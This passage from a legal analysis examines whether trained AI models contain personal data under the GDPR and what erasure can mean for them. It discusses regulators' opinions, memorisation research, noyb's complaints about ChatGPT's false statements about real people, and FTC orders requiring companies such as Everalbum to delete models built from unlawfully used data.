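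An authority may also accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that anyone can download. An output filter may make a chatbot less likely to reveal Mia's phone number, but it doesn't protect against someone who has the weights and can run them without the filter. A developer that publishes its weights therefore cannot rely on an output filter to claim that they are anonymous.

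### Whether the EDPB's test covers inferences

Among the training methods, the EDPB singles out differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no one person's records make much difference to the result. In its simplest form the guarantee is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here D and D′ are datasets that differ only in one person's records, M(D) is the model trained on D, S is any set of possible models, and ε is a small number that sets how strong the protection is. Suppose ε is 0.1, so e^ε is about 1.105. If training with John's records has a 10% chance of producing a model that classifies him as a gamer, training without them must have at least a 9% chance of doing so.

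The guarantee limits memorisation, so the model reveals little that depends on John's records. But it can still learn that 55% of teenagers are gamers and, if someone tells it that John is a teenager, guess that he plays.

It is unclear whether such a model would pass the EDPB's test. In one paragraph the EDPB asks authorities to check that no output relates to the people whose data the developer used in training. Read literally, a model that makes a guess about John fails that check if his records were in the dataset. The EDPB also mentions personal data that are inaccurate because the model has statistically inferred them. But on this reading, hardly any model that can discuss people would pass. The model would also hold John's data because he was one of 10,000 teenagers in the dataset, but not the data of a classmate who wasn't in it, even if it made the same guess about both.

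The narrower reading is more plausible. The EDPB presents differential privacy as crucial evidence of anonymity, which would make little sense if ordinary guesses kept a model from counting as anonymous. It also notes that developers often design models to make inferences about people outside the training data, and does not treat this as a sign that the model contains those people's data.

Even on the narrower reading, the test covers more than word-for-word copies. If John posted about his new headset and his late-night streams, and the model infers that he is a gamer, that inference comes from his data even though he never wrote it. The fact that a record was in the training data can also reveal personal information. For example, if a developer trained a model only on records of an addiction clinic's patients, anyone who established that John's record was in the dataset would learn that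 he was a patient. The EDPB treats this risk as relevant to anonymity. HmbBfDI discounts it, because showing that a developer probably used a record does not show that the model stores it.

### Models built on unlawfully processed data

The EDPB considers that if a developer had no legal basis for processing the training data, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the data concerned. If erasing only part of the dataset is not possible, the authority may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. Any such order must be proportionate. The authority can weigh the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and the cost and feasibility of the measure, and should consider whether retraining the model would solve the problem. The EDPB adds that an authority can order erasure even if nobody has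 requested it.

How the original breach affects later use of the model depends on who is using it and whether it still contains personal data. If the developer uses a model that still contains personal data, the authority has to decide how far the breach affects that use. When the developer relies on legitimate interests, a legal basis that requires weighing its interests against people's rights, the breach counts against the developer.

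A company that uses another developer's model should have checked how the developer obtained the data, particularly if a regulator or court had already found a breach. Article 19, which covers telling recipients about an erasure, may also oblige the developer to notify that company.

The GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, so the EDPB accepts that its later use can be lawful even if its training breached the regulation. The data protection authority can still act against the training itself, and Hamburg agrees on this point. But Hamburg assumes that LLMs are anonymous, while the EDPB requires proof.

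This leaves a gap for inferences. A developer could unlawfully train a model on thousands of people's purchases, show that none of their records can be extracted, and keep using it to predict who is pregnant or in debt. Those predictions are personal data about the people they concern and need their own legal basis. But the people whose purchases trained the model would have no claim on it once it was anonymous. To prevent this, an authority would have to act on the training itself.

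The EDPB also suggests voluntary measures that can help a developer justify its processing. One is to accept erasure requests even when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies. Another is to let people report memorised data with the prompts that reveal them, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and try unlearning. Unlearning techniques change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen the data.

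### Someone who only downloads the weights

The EDPB wrote its opinion before the CJEU ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), a case about coded comments passed to Deloitte. The EDPB had supported the regulator, the EDPS, which argued that coded data remain personal data for everyone as long as a key exists. The CJEU held that they are not personal data for recipients that can neither undo the coding nor identify people by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The phrase "another person" in the test of identifiability covers only people who have, or may have, access to the means of identifying someone.

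For some models, but not all, someone who downloads the weights without the training data holds no personal data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on coded patient records and a research group downloads it. An attack might recover a record consisting of an age, a diagnosis and a length of stay, but only the hospital can connect it with a name. The weights could then be personal data for the hospital but not for the researchers, and a patient could ask only the hospital to remove her record.

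An LLM trained on web pages is different because it has often memorised the name too. Unlike Deloitte, someone who downloads an LLM and gets Mia Müller's name and phone number in one answer doesn't need a key to identify her.

The ruling also limits how much a publisher of weights can benefit from it. According to the CJEU, otherwise impersonal data can become personal when a controller makes them available to people who have reasonable means of identifying someone, and the data are then indirectly personal for the controller too. A developer that puts weights online for anyone to download will struggle to rule out that some downloaders could identify someone by combining what they extract with other information.

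The CJEU also stressed in its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that the duty to tell people who will receive their data is assessed at the time of collection and from the controller's point of view. The same reasoning would require the hospital to tell patients about planned recipients of a model that contains their data, even if the recipients could not identify anyone. That would help a patient find out where copies went, but it would not oblige the recipients to delete anything. If the hospital had published the weights openly, it might not know who the recipients were.

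Like Hamburg's argument, this one depends on identification, so it does little to settle whether the right to erasure reaches inferences. If a downloader types John's name and some facts about him into the model and it guesses that he is a gamer, the downloader has supplied the identity. The guess is then personal data in the downloader's hands, whatever the weights contain.

### Memorisation as the test

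Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), of the University of Tübingen, reject Hamburg's position. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, they argue that an LLM is itself personal data if someone can reasonably extract data about identifiable people that the model memorised in training. They cite estimates that LLMs memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word, with the risk higher for larger models and for passages that are repeated often.

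They also answer the Danish data protection authority, which in 2023 had compared a model to a statistical report produced from personal data but containing only aggregated conclusions. Unlike with a statistical report, anyone can ask an LLM about a person by name and get an answer. Those answers are based on probabilities and are often wrong, but inaccurate information can still be personal data.

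To show that weights hold facts about people, Nolte and colleagues used GPT-J 6B, an openly available LLM. When they gave it the words "The last name of the president of the USA is", it continued with "Trump". They then edited the relevant weights so that the model answered "Macron". The model still gave the same answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower. But when they asked about the US president in different words, it still answered "Trump".

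The experiment supports their claim that the weights can contain a fact about an identifiable person, and it shows how hard such a fact is to remove. It is weaker evidence about ordinary people. Nolte and colleagues chose a president to avoid exposing anyone's private data, but his name appears in so many documents that no single one matters. The experiment doesn't show whether a model retains something from one post by John, and the answer can differ from post to post.

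Some older kinds of model clearly hold personal data if their training records are about identifiable people. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by comparing it with the most similar known cases, keeps its training records as part of the model, so deleting one person's record is straightforward. The Hamburg paper deals only with LLMs.

Nolte and colleagues conclude that calling the whole model personal data would mean that downloading, sharing or fine-tuning it each requires a legal basis. It seems more accurate to say that the model contains personal data. An archive with one letter about Mia Müller contains her data, but her right to erasure would cover only that letter. Removing one person's data from a model is harder than removing a letter from an archive. Nolte and colleagues accept that retraining is often not possible, and suggest that some providers might be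 able to filter outputs instead of removing data from the weights.

Extraction of training data has clear limits as a test for inferences. Nolte and colleagues include information that a model reproduces in generalised form, so a paraphrase of John's post would count. But they recognise that personal data can also come from the user. If someone asks a chatbot to correct a CV, the reply contains personal data that the model never stored. The same reasoning applies to a guess about John that the model bases on details in the question.

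Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, took a similarly broad view of memorisation in its 2025 *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, which asked companies, researchers and civil society for evidence. It counted analogous reproductions as well as literal ones, as long as they help to identify a person. It also considered that LLMs generally cannot be reliably and completely anonymised, given the amount of training data. Its position differs considerably from that of Hamburg's authority, which is one of Germany's state authorities.

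The BfDI asked how developers handle erasure requests about a model, and how much personal data their models memorise. Its hardest question was whether a model processes all the personal data it has memorised each time it answers a prompt. All the weights may contribute to a reply about the weather, including any that encode Mia's phone number. If that counts as processing her data, a company would need a legal basis for it even if the number never appeared in a reply, and filtering the output would not be enough.

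Comments closed on 31 August 2025. The BfDI promised to publish them with a report on the main results, and said that the consultation would not predetermine its position. In September 2024, the authorities' joint conference had already gone further than the consultation, stating that in the vast majority of cases one cannot rule out that LLMs process personal data.

### Looking at the chatbot instead of the weights

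Data protection lawyers Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm think regulators should not be asking whether an LLM stores personal data. In an IAPP article, they accept Hamburg's technical description but argue that the GDPR defines personal data by function. In their view, Hamburg considered only the tokens' content, not the purpose or result of using them.

Moerel and Storm argue that an LLM provider should answer for what its chatbot says about people, just as a search engine answers for its results. In *Google Spain* (2014) and *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU held a search engine responsible for the results it shows for a person's name, because such a list can seriously affect that person's privacy. The Court did not ask whether the search engine stored the information itself.

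Moerel and Storm also see a practical problem with Hamburg's approach. Many companies build products on an LLM that they reach over the internet and cannot alter. If only those companies had to deal with complaints, nobody with control over the model would be responsible for correcting it. The provider can train the model to refuse certain questions or block false answers, and Moerel and Storm report that the main providers already do so. Where a developer has published the weights, the company using them can add its own safeguards.

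Of these approaches, this one covers inferences best. John would only need to show that the system produces a statement about him, not that the statement came from his post or that he was in the training data. This approach also avoids the odd result of treating John and his classmate differently.

Moerel and Storm go further and conclude that the tokens in the model can relate to a person, because the chatbot may produce personal data when someone asks about that person. This reasoning is too broad, because a chatbot can be asked about anybody, so the same weights would relate to everyone it might discuss, including people born after its training. Similarly, exam questions are not the candidate's data, although examiners use them to assess the candidate. It is simpler to treat the output as the person's data, for which the provider is responsible, and to treat the weights as personal data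 only where they retain something about that person in particular.

The search engine had to remove links from the results for a person's name, but the pages stayed online. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to block the statement without changing the model's weights. One issue in the complaints about ChatGPT's false statements is whether that is enough.

### Copyright and the trained model

Copyright holders have raised a similar question about whether models contain their works. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in answer to simple questions. The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised them, because the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that this memorisation was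 a reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics existed in the weights only as probabilities. The judgment was open to appeal.

The court's findings bear on two of Hamburg's arguments. They show that people can obtain some memorised texts without a sophisticated attack, and that a match can be too close to explain by chance. If the weights can hold a song's lyrics, they can also hold a news report about Mia Müller. But most personal information, unlike famous lyrics, does not appear on many websites, so the ruling does not show how often models memorise it.

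A year later, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the CJEU in its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*. A Hungarian publisher had sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, which retrieved the publisher's news articles from the web to answer users' questions. Szpunar (2026) treats using works for training as involving acts of reproduction, and discusses the trained model separately from the copying before and during training. He regards the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on this publisher's articles, and he warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional.

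The Advocate General nevertheless advised that EU law generally lets developers train on protected works under an exception for text and data mining, according to the CJEU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). EU copyright law defines such mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The GDPR has no equivalent exception, so a developer that lawfully copies an article for training still needs a legal basis for processing the personal data in it.

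Copyright and data protection law differ most over inferences. Szpunar stresses that the press publishers' right protects how an article expresses the news, not the facts it reports. If a chatbot tells users in its own words that Mia Müller has lied, the newspaper that first reported it may have no claim. Mia's data protection rights depend on whether the statement is about her, not on its wording. A copyright court can therefore consider only memorised text, but its test will miss paraphrases, deductions and guesses, all of which can be personal data.

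Szpunar's opinion also covers statements that may not come from the weights. When a chatbot retrieves a page while answering, it can repeat a claim about Mia that was never in its training data, and changing the model would not prevent this. He would hold the provider responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. The CJEU has not yet ruled, and the Advocate General's opinion does not bind it.

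## ChatGPT's false statements about real people

Chatbots sometimes produce false statements about real people, and the company that runs the chatbot may hold no record containing those statements. The campaign group noyb has brought two complaints about such statements against OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT. Regulators have not yet decided either complaint.

### A wrong date of birth

noyb filed the first complaint with Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Schrems confirmed that he was the complainant, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). He had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to tell him where it came from. OpenAI did not identify a source and answered that it could not correct the date, only block data on certain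 prompts. In noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the group quotes the company's explanation that factual accuracy in large language models "remains an area of active research".

OpenAI gave Italy's regulator, the Garante, a more hopeful account, which the Garante's decision *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) summarises. OpenAI said that people could report a false statement by email, and that it would then try to correct the error, for example by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples). If that proved too difficult, it would stop the person's information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT could then stop giving any answers about a public figure because of one wrong date.

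Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI's is in Dublin, so the complaint went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending in December 2025, according to the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

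### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had been found dead in a pond in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son (noyb, 2025, second complaint). No such crime took place, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between two of them is close to the one in the story.

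Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. In March 2025 noyb took the case to the data protection authority in Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him. It also requested a temporary restriction on processing his data and suggested a fine.

noyb relied on Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, under which a controller must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. This is a useful route for someone in Holmen's position, because the controller owes that duty whether or not anyone has made a request under Article 17.

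According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case and looking for new ways to reduce hallucinations. By then it had released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web when someone asks about a person, and noyb accepts in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that the murder story had stopped appearing. But the original conversation remained on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI trains on conversations by default. The company told the Italian regulator that it first separates conversations from accounts and filters out personal identifiers. If the filter missed Holmen's name, the unsourced story could become part of the training data.

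noyb had tried to keep the case out of Ireland by complaining only about the US company. It argued that the Dublin office, where a LinkedIn search showed 22 employees, mostly in sales and customer support, had no real say over the model. The attempt failed, and by June 2025 the DPC was the lead authority. noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, with no new entry since that June.

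The DPC may never rule on either complaint. Of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded in 2025, 163 ended in an amicable resolution and only six in a decision, according to *DPC Publishes Annual Report For 2025* (McGinley, 2026). None of the three inquiries the DPC opened that year concerned OpenAI.

One of these resolutions, described in the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), involved a person who had complained in the Netherlands and wanted a copy of all their data that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI answered that it has no index linking its training data to individuals. It said it could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find every passage about the person. It found no instance of the complainant's email address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training. The Commission closed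 the case when the complainant did not reply. A similar search for Holmen might find web pages that mention him, but it would not find the murder story if the model made it up.

### Italy's order and the annulled fine

Italy's regulator, the Garante, had already ordered OpenAI to provide a remedy for false statements. It temporarily stopped the company from processing Italian users' data in March 2023, and the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had to provide an online tool through which people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, could have incorrect data in its answers corrected. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to erase their personal data on request. The Garante did not specify what OpenAI would have to erase if the error did not appear in any record.

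OpenAI introduced a form for requesting the removal of personal data, but warned that submitting it did not guarantee removal from ChatGPT's outputs, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that the company had failed to:

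- report a data breach to the Garante;
- show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began;
- inform people properly about the use of their data;
- check users' ages;
- carry out an earlier information campaign as ordered.

*Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) also lists accuracy among the breaches, but the Garante did not decide that point. It considered the inaccuracy still ongoing after February 2024, when the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish establishment, so it sent this part of the case to Ireland.

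The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, holding that once OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland, the Garante should have transferred the entire investigation, including the breaches that had already ended (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm Advant Nctm expects the DPC to take up the allegations. Austria, Norway and Italy have thus all sent the question of false statements to the same regulator.

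### Why there may be nothing to delete

Austrian Post kept its guess about the lawyer's politics in a database field, which it could find and clear. ChatGPT instead generates each answer token by token when someone asks. The training data probably contained many news reports about Norwegians and little or nothing about Holmen. Once the answer stated that he had "gained attention due to a tragic event", words about a death became likely, and then words about a trial. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI has established the cause.

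The true details are also hard to trace. The model may have memorised a page about the family, ChatGPT may have drawn on something Holmen had typed, or the details may have been right by chance. The story may therefore combine memorised data, which a developer could in principle remove, with invented details that appear in no record.

A chatbot usually chooses tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a false statement appears with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 2% of answers about a man contain a false accusation, someone who asks ten times has an 18% chance of seeing it, and someone who asks 50 times has a 64% chance. A few answers without the accusation are therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked.

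### Whether an invented statement is personal data

The text of the GDPR supports treating the murder story as Holmen's personal data, since information need not be true to count. The story is about him, and neighbours would treat him differently if they believed it, so it meets the content and effect criteria from the Irish exam case. The model calculated the story instead of looking it up, but Austrian Post's ratings were also calculated and still counted as personal data.

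One objection is that the model was not referring to Holmen and only produced words that tend to follow a name. This is somewhat persuasive when many people share the name. If someone asks about "John Smith" and the chatbot replies that he robbed a bank in 1987, the answer may not identify anybody. Holmen's full name is much rarer, and the answer also gave his town and the number of his sons. Those details make him identifiable and the accusation easier to believe.

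Another view is that a chatbot's statement is information about a person only if it reads as fact. If a user asks for a comic story in which John robs a bank, nobody would take the result for a report. If the user asks who John is and the chatbot includes the same robbery in his biography, a reader may well believe it, so that answer would be information about John.

The distinction matters, but it fits better under accuracy than under the definition of personal data. Article 4(1) does not require anyone to believe the information, and a humiliating story about a named person can harm them even if every reader knows it is fiction. But under the Irish exam ruling, accuracy depends on what the data are for. The biography is inaccurate because the user asked for facts, while the comic story is not inaccurate because it was never meant to report what John did.

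OpenAI could argue in its defence that it processes data to train its model, and not necessarily to give accurate information. A taskforce of EU regulators accepted that this was the purpose, but added that users are likely to take the answers as accurate whether or not they are, as the Garante recounts. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports that the taskforce considered warnings about unreliable answers helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* reports that the taskforce did not accept technical impossibility as an excuse either. These views were preliminary, but they would leave OpenAI little room to rely on a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

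After Holmen's conversation, the story was stored in his chat history and was clearly data that OpenAI held. If OpenAI deletes the conversation, all that remains is the possibility of a similar answer. Article 17 obliges a controller to erase data, and a sentence that nobody has generated is hard to call data. An order to prevent such a sentence looks more like the ban on repetition that the Austrian courts imposed on Austrian Post, and a court would have to find a legal basis for it.

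### What erasure could mean for an invention

OpenAI could delete the conversation, filter the output, change the weights or retrain the model. Only deleting the conversation is erasure in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't prevent the same accusation from appearing in a new answer.

An output filter could stop ChatGPT from answering questions about Holmen. noyb objects that this only hides false information, and that the GDPR applies equally to data a company keeps internally and data it shares. The objection is strong when the model has memorised an error, such as a wrong date of birth that appears on several websites, but weaker when the model has invented a story, because there may be no stored falsehood behind the filter. In that case a reliable filter would remove most of the harm, though it might also block answers about other people with the same name.

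noyb requested fine-tuning, which requires OpenAI to decide what the model should answer. For Schrems, OpenAI could train it to give his correct date of birth. For Holmen, it would have to either teach the model facts about a private person or train it to answer that it has no information about him. The second option is better for his privacy and probably closer to what he wants, but it may fail when someone words the question differently. When researchers edited a model's answer about the US president, the change did not carry over to reworded questions.

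noyb says that Holmen cannot be sure the false output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. But retraining would not give him that certainty either. If the accusation came from general patterns in crime reporting, a model trained without any page about him could still produce it, since those patterns come from reports about other people. Retraining would help only with whatever the model had memorised about him, or with the false story itself if the conversation had entered the training data.

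Web search seems to have ended the murder story by giving the model text about the man to base its answers on. Searching removes nothing from the weights, and its success depends on what others have published about him.

### Correct guesses about strangers

A model can also produce true statements about people without having a record of them. In 2023 Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this in *Beyond Memorization*. They read comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status wherever the text gave enough clues. Then they gave the comments to nine language models and asked for the same characteristics.

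In one example from Staab and his colleagues, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The model guessed that the user lived in Melbourne, which is associated with this way of turning across traffic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, matched the researchers' label with its first guess about 85% of the time, and with one of its first three guesses about 95% of the time. It was most accurate on sex, at around 97%, and got location right 86% of the time. It was least accurate on income, at a little over 60%, although it only had to choose between four broad bands. The researchers estimated that it was 240 times faster than people and cost a hundredth as much.

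The researchers could not check most labels against the users' real lives, so the figures measure how often the model agreed with careful human readers. When they first ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool to remove identifying details, the model's accuracy on location fell to about 55%.

The comments were several years old, so some might have been in GPT-4's training data. A follow-up study in 2024 by Hanna Yukhymenko and other members of the group avoided this problem by using comments written by AI models playing invented people. Since those people did not exist, the guesses could not have come from training records about them. The results led to the same conclusions.

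Later systems have gone further. In 2025 Weidi Luo and colleagues gave 50 photographs to OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length and can zoom in on details. It placed 60% of them within a mile of where they were taken. In early 2026 Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested AI agents on the accounts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, after removing details that directly identified them. An agent with web access correctly named about two-thirds of the users, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were correct.

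That last result affects what counts as personal data, because Recital 26's test of whether a person is identifiable depends partly on the cost and time needed to identify them. If an agent can identify the person behind a pseudonymous account cheaply and in minutes, a company will find it harder to argue that posts without names are anonymous.

Deleting someone's training records does little to prevent such guesses. Suppose John lives in Melbourne and persuades a developer to retrain its model without anything he has written. If a stranger then pastes John's latest post about hook turns into the chatbot, the model can still guess where John lives, because it learned from driving guides and other people's posts that hook turns are common in Melbourne.

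John would do better to have the posts deleted where they were published. Under Article 17(2), a site that made his data public and has to erase it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that he wants copies and links removed. If a company runs his remaining posts through a model and saves "lives in Melbourne" under his name, he can ask the company to erase that inference on the usual grounds. But if a private individual makes the guess out of curiosity, the GDPR may not apply to that person, because Article 2(2)(c) excludes purely personal activities.

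## Everalbum and Clearview: orders to delete what was built from the data

A model that learned from other people's posts can still infer where John lives after its developer deletes everything he wrote. Deleting the model would prevent this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, made the photo app company Everalbum delete the models it had developed with its users' photos. The same year, Hamburg's data protection authority told Clearview AI, a face recognition company, to delete the mathematical template of one man's face, but not the neural network that had computed it.

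### How a face becomes a template

A face recognition network turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers, called a template or face embedding. During training, the developer adjusts the weights until two photos of the same person give similar lists and photos of different people give dissimilar ones. To identify a stranger, the system computes a template from the new photo and looks for the closest one in its database. One common measure of closeness is the distance

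d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

Real templates often contain hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. If two photos of John give (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), the distance between them is about 0.14. If a photo of someone else gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.3), its distance from John's first photo is about 1.14, so the system matches the two photos of John.

A face template describes one person, as a credit score does. The model uses its weights to turn any face into a template, including the faces of people whose photos the developer never had.

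### What Everalbum had to delete

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored people's photos and grouped them by the faces in them. The company trained its face recognition on those photos, both for the app and for business customers. According to *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about their control over this use and had led them to believe that deactivating an account deleted their photos, when it did not.

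The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete three things:

- the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, within 30 days;
- the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented to them, within 90 days;
- "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users, also within 90 days.

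The Everalbum order defines biometric information to include ordinary pictures of people. Everalbum could keep a user's embedding if that user consented, but it had to delete the models regardless of consent. The order covered models built even "in part" from users' photos, which mattered because Everalbum had combined those photos with public datasets. The FTC did not have to show that a model had memorised a face or that anyone could recover a photo from it.

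Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it paid no fine. The FTC generally could not fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and it urged Congress to give it that power in a letter about the case. The order's main effect on the company was therefore probably the loss of its models.

Everalbum had closed the app in September 2020, before the order became final. It later renamed itself Paravision and continued to sell face recognition to businesses and governments. In its compliance report, Paravision confirmed the deletions and said it had trained the technology it was now selling on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area that were contractually required to obtain consent. The company added that its technology ranked among the best in the Face Recognition Vendor Tests,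 a US government benchmark.

The order therefore took away what Everalbum had gained from its users' photos, but not its ability to recognise faces. If a Paravision customer photographs a former Ever user, the new network can compute a template of that face, just as the old one could.

### One man's template at Clearview

Clearview AI, a US company, scraped photos from websites and social media and made them searchable by face. Its database reportedly held more than 3 billion images. Matthias Marx, who lives in Hamburg, discovered that he was in it and complained to the city's data protection authority in February 2020. He wanted Clearview to delete both his pictures and his template.

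In a January 2021 letter, HmbBfDI (2021) agreed with Marx about the template, which it called a hash value. The template was biometric data because Clearview had computed it with a special technical procedure and it could identify him uniquely. Such data fall under Article 9, and Clearview had neither Marx's consent nor any other exception. The processing was therefore unlawful, which gave him a ground for erasure. The authority added that it could order deletion even without a request from the person.

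The letter covered only the template. noyb's *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021) criticised the authority for leaving Marx's photos in the database and for protecting only him. Clearview could compute the template again as long as it had the network and a photo of him. Austrian Post could also have recalculated its ratings, but Austria's authority had banned further processing as well as ordering deletion.

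The letter gave notice of an intended order, though people often describe it as the order itself. Clearview had until 12 February 2021 to delete the template, and could comment on the intended order before then. The case log kept by noyb lists no formal deletion order after that, and ends in December 2022 with a decision to take "no more supervisory measures".

Other European authorities did issue decisions. Austria's authority told Clearview to delete another complainant's data but imposed no fine or general ban, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. Greece's authority fined the company €20 million and ordered it to delete biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *Greek regulator fines Clearview €20M and orders biometric data deleted*.

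Marx would have found it hard to get the network deleted as well. HmbBfDI made no finding that Clearview had trained it on his photos. Even with such a finding, a network that processes anybody's face resembles the exam questions in the Irish case, which were not the candidate's data. Marx would have had to show that the weights retained something specific to him.

| What the company held | FTC and Everalbum | Hamburg and Clearview |
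|---|---|---|
| Photos | Delete for users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | Not covered |
| Templates | Delete unless the user consented | Delete for one man |
| The network | Delete | Not covered |

### Later FTC orders

Before Everalbum, in 2019, the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from data it had collected from Facebook users by deception. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete models built with data that its weight-loss app, Kurbo, had unlawfully collected from children. Similar orders in 2023 covered Ring, which makes home cameras, and Edmodo, an education platform, but Ring could keep a model if deleting it was technically infeasible.

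Some commentators also count Amazon's 2023 settlement over its Alexa voice assistant among these orders. The FTC had accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings unlawfully and using them to improve its speech recognition. But as Wilf-Townsend points out, the order did not make Amazon delete any existing model. It only barred the company from using deleted recordings to create or improve models.

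The pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled in 2024 over a face recognition system that had wrongly identified customers as criminals. The settlement required it to delete the customers' photos and videos and any models derived from them. Because the system itself was harming people, deleting it also protected future customers.

The FTC last clearly used the remedy on 13 January 2025, in orders against the data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics. It appears not to have ordered a company to delete a model since Donald Trump returned to office a week later. Its settlements with Disney, over children's data, and with the dating site OkCupid, over users' photos, required no deletion. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, Hughes and Whitford (2026) quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view such deletion as "the more extreme measures", although all options remained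 open.

The change fits a wider policy. A January 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's AI order (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The FTC has since set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, saying the order burdened innovation (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

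The models in the OkCupid case were deleted anyway, though the FTC had not accused the AI company that trained them, Clarifai, of wrongdoing. OkCupid had given Clarifai 3 million users' photos in 2014, in breach of OkCupid's own privacy policy. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that in April 2026, after the settlement, Clarifai deleted the photos and the face recognition models trained on them. By then Clarifai had had 12 years to benefit from the photos, and it did not say how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

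### A remedy for the regulator, not a right for the user

Under these orders, a company loses its models because it broke the law, usually by collecting or keeping data unlawfully. An Ever user who had understood and accepted the face recognition and then changed her mind could not have made Everalbum delete anything on this basis. A person whose data a company misused cannot demand such an order either, because the FTC chooses its own cases. Some US commentators have proposed model deletion as an individual privacy right, but Wilf-Townsend found no law that had created one.

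The legal basis is also thin. The FTC has imposed the remedy through settlements, so no court had examined its limits when Wilf-Townsend wrote. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the provision under which the FTC seeks injunctions does not let it recover money for past violations. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion survives this ruling because it involves no payment and prevents future use.

In a case about biometric data, Texas has asked a court to make Meta delete models. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models in its copyright suit, under a provision of US copyright law that allows but does not require a court to order it.

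### The case for deleting the model too

Companies generally collect data to build something, so if Everalbum had deleted its users' photos and kept the models, it would have kept most of what it wanted from the photos. A regulator could try to cancel the gain with a fine, but it would have to estimate what the model was worth, and the company could pay and keep using the model. Ordering the company to delete the model avoids the estimate and also stops the company from using the old model to help train the next one, for example by generating artificial training images.

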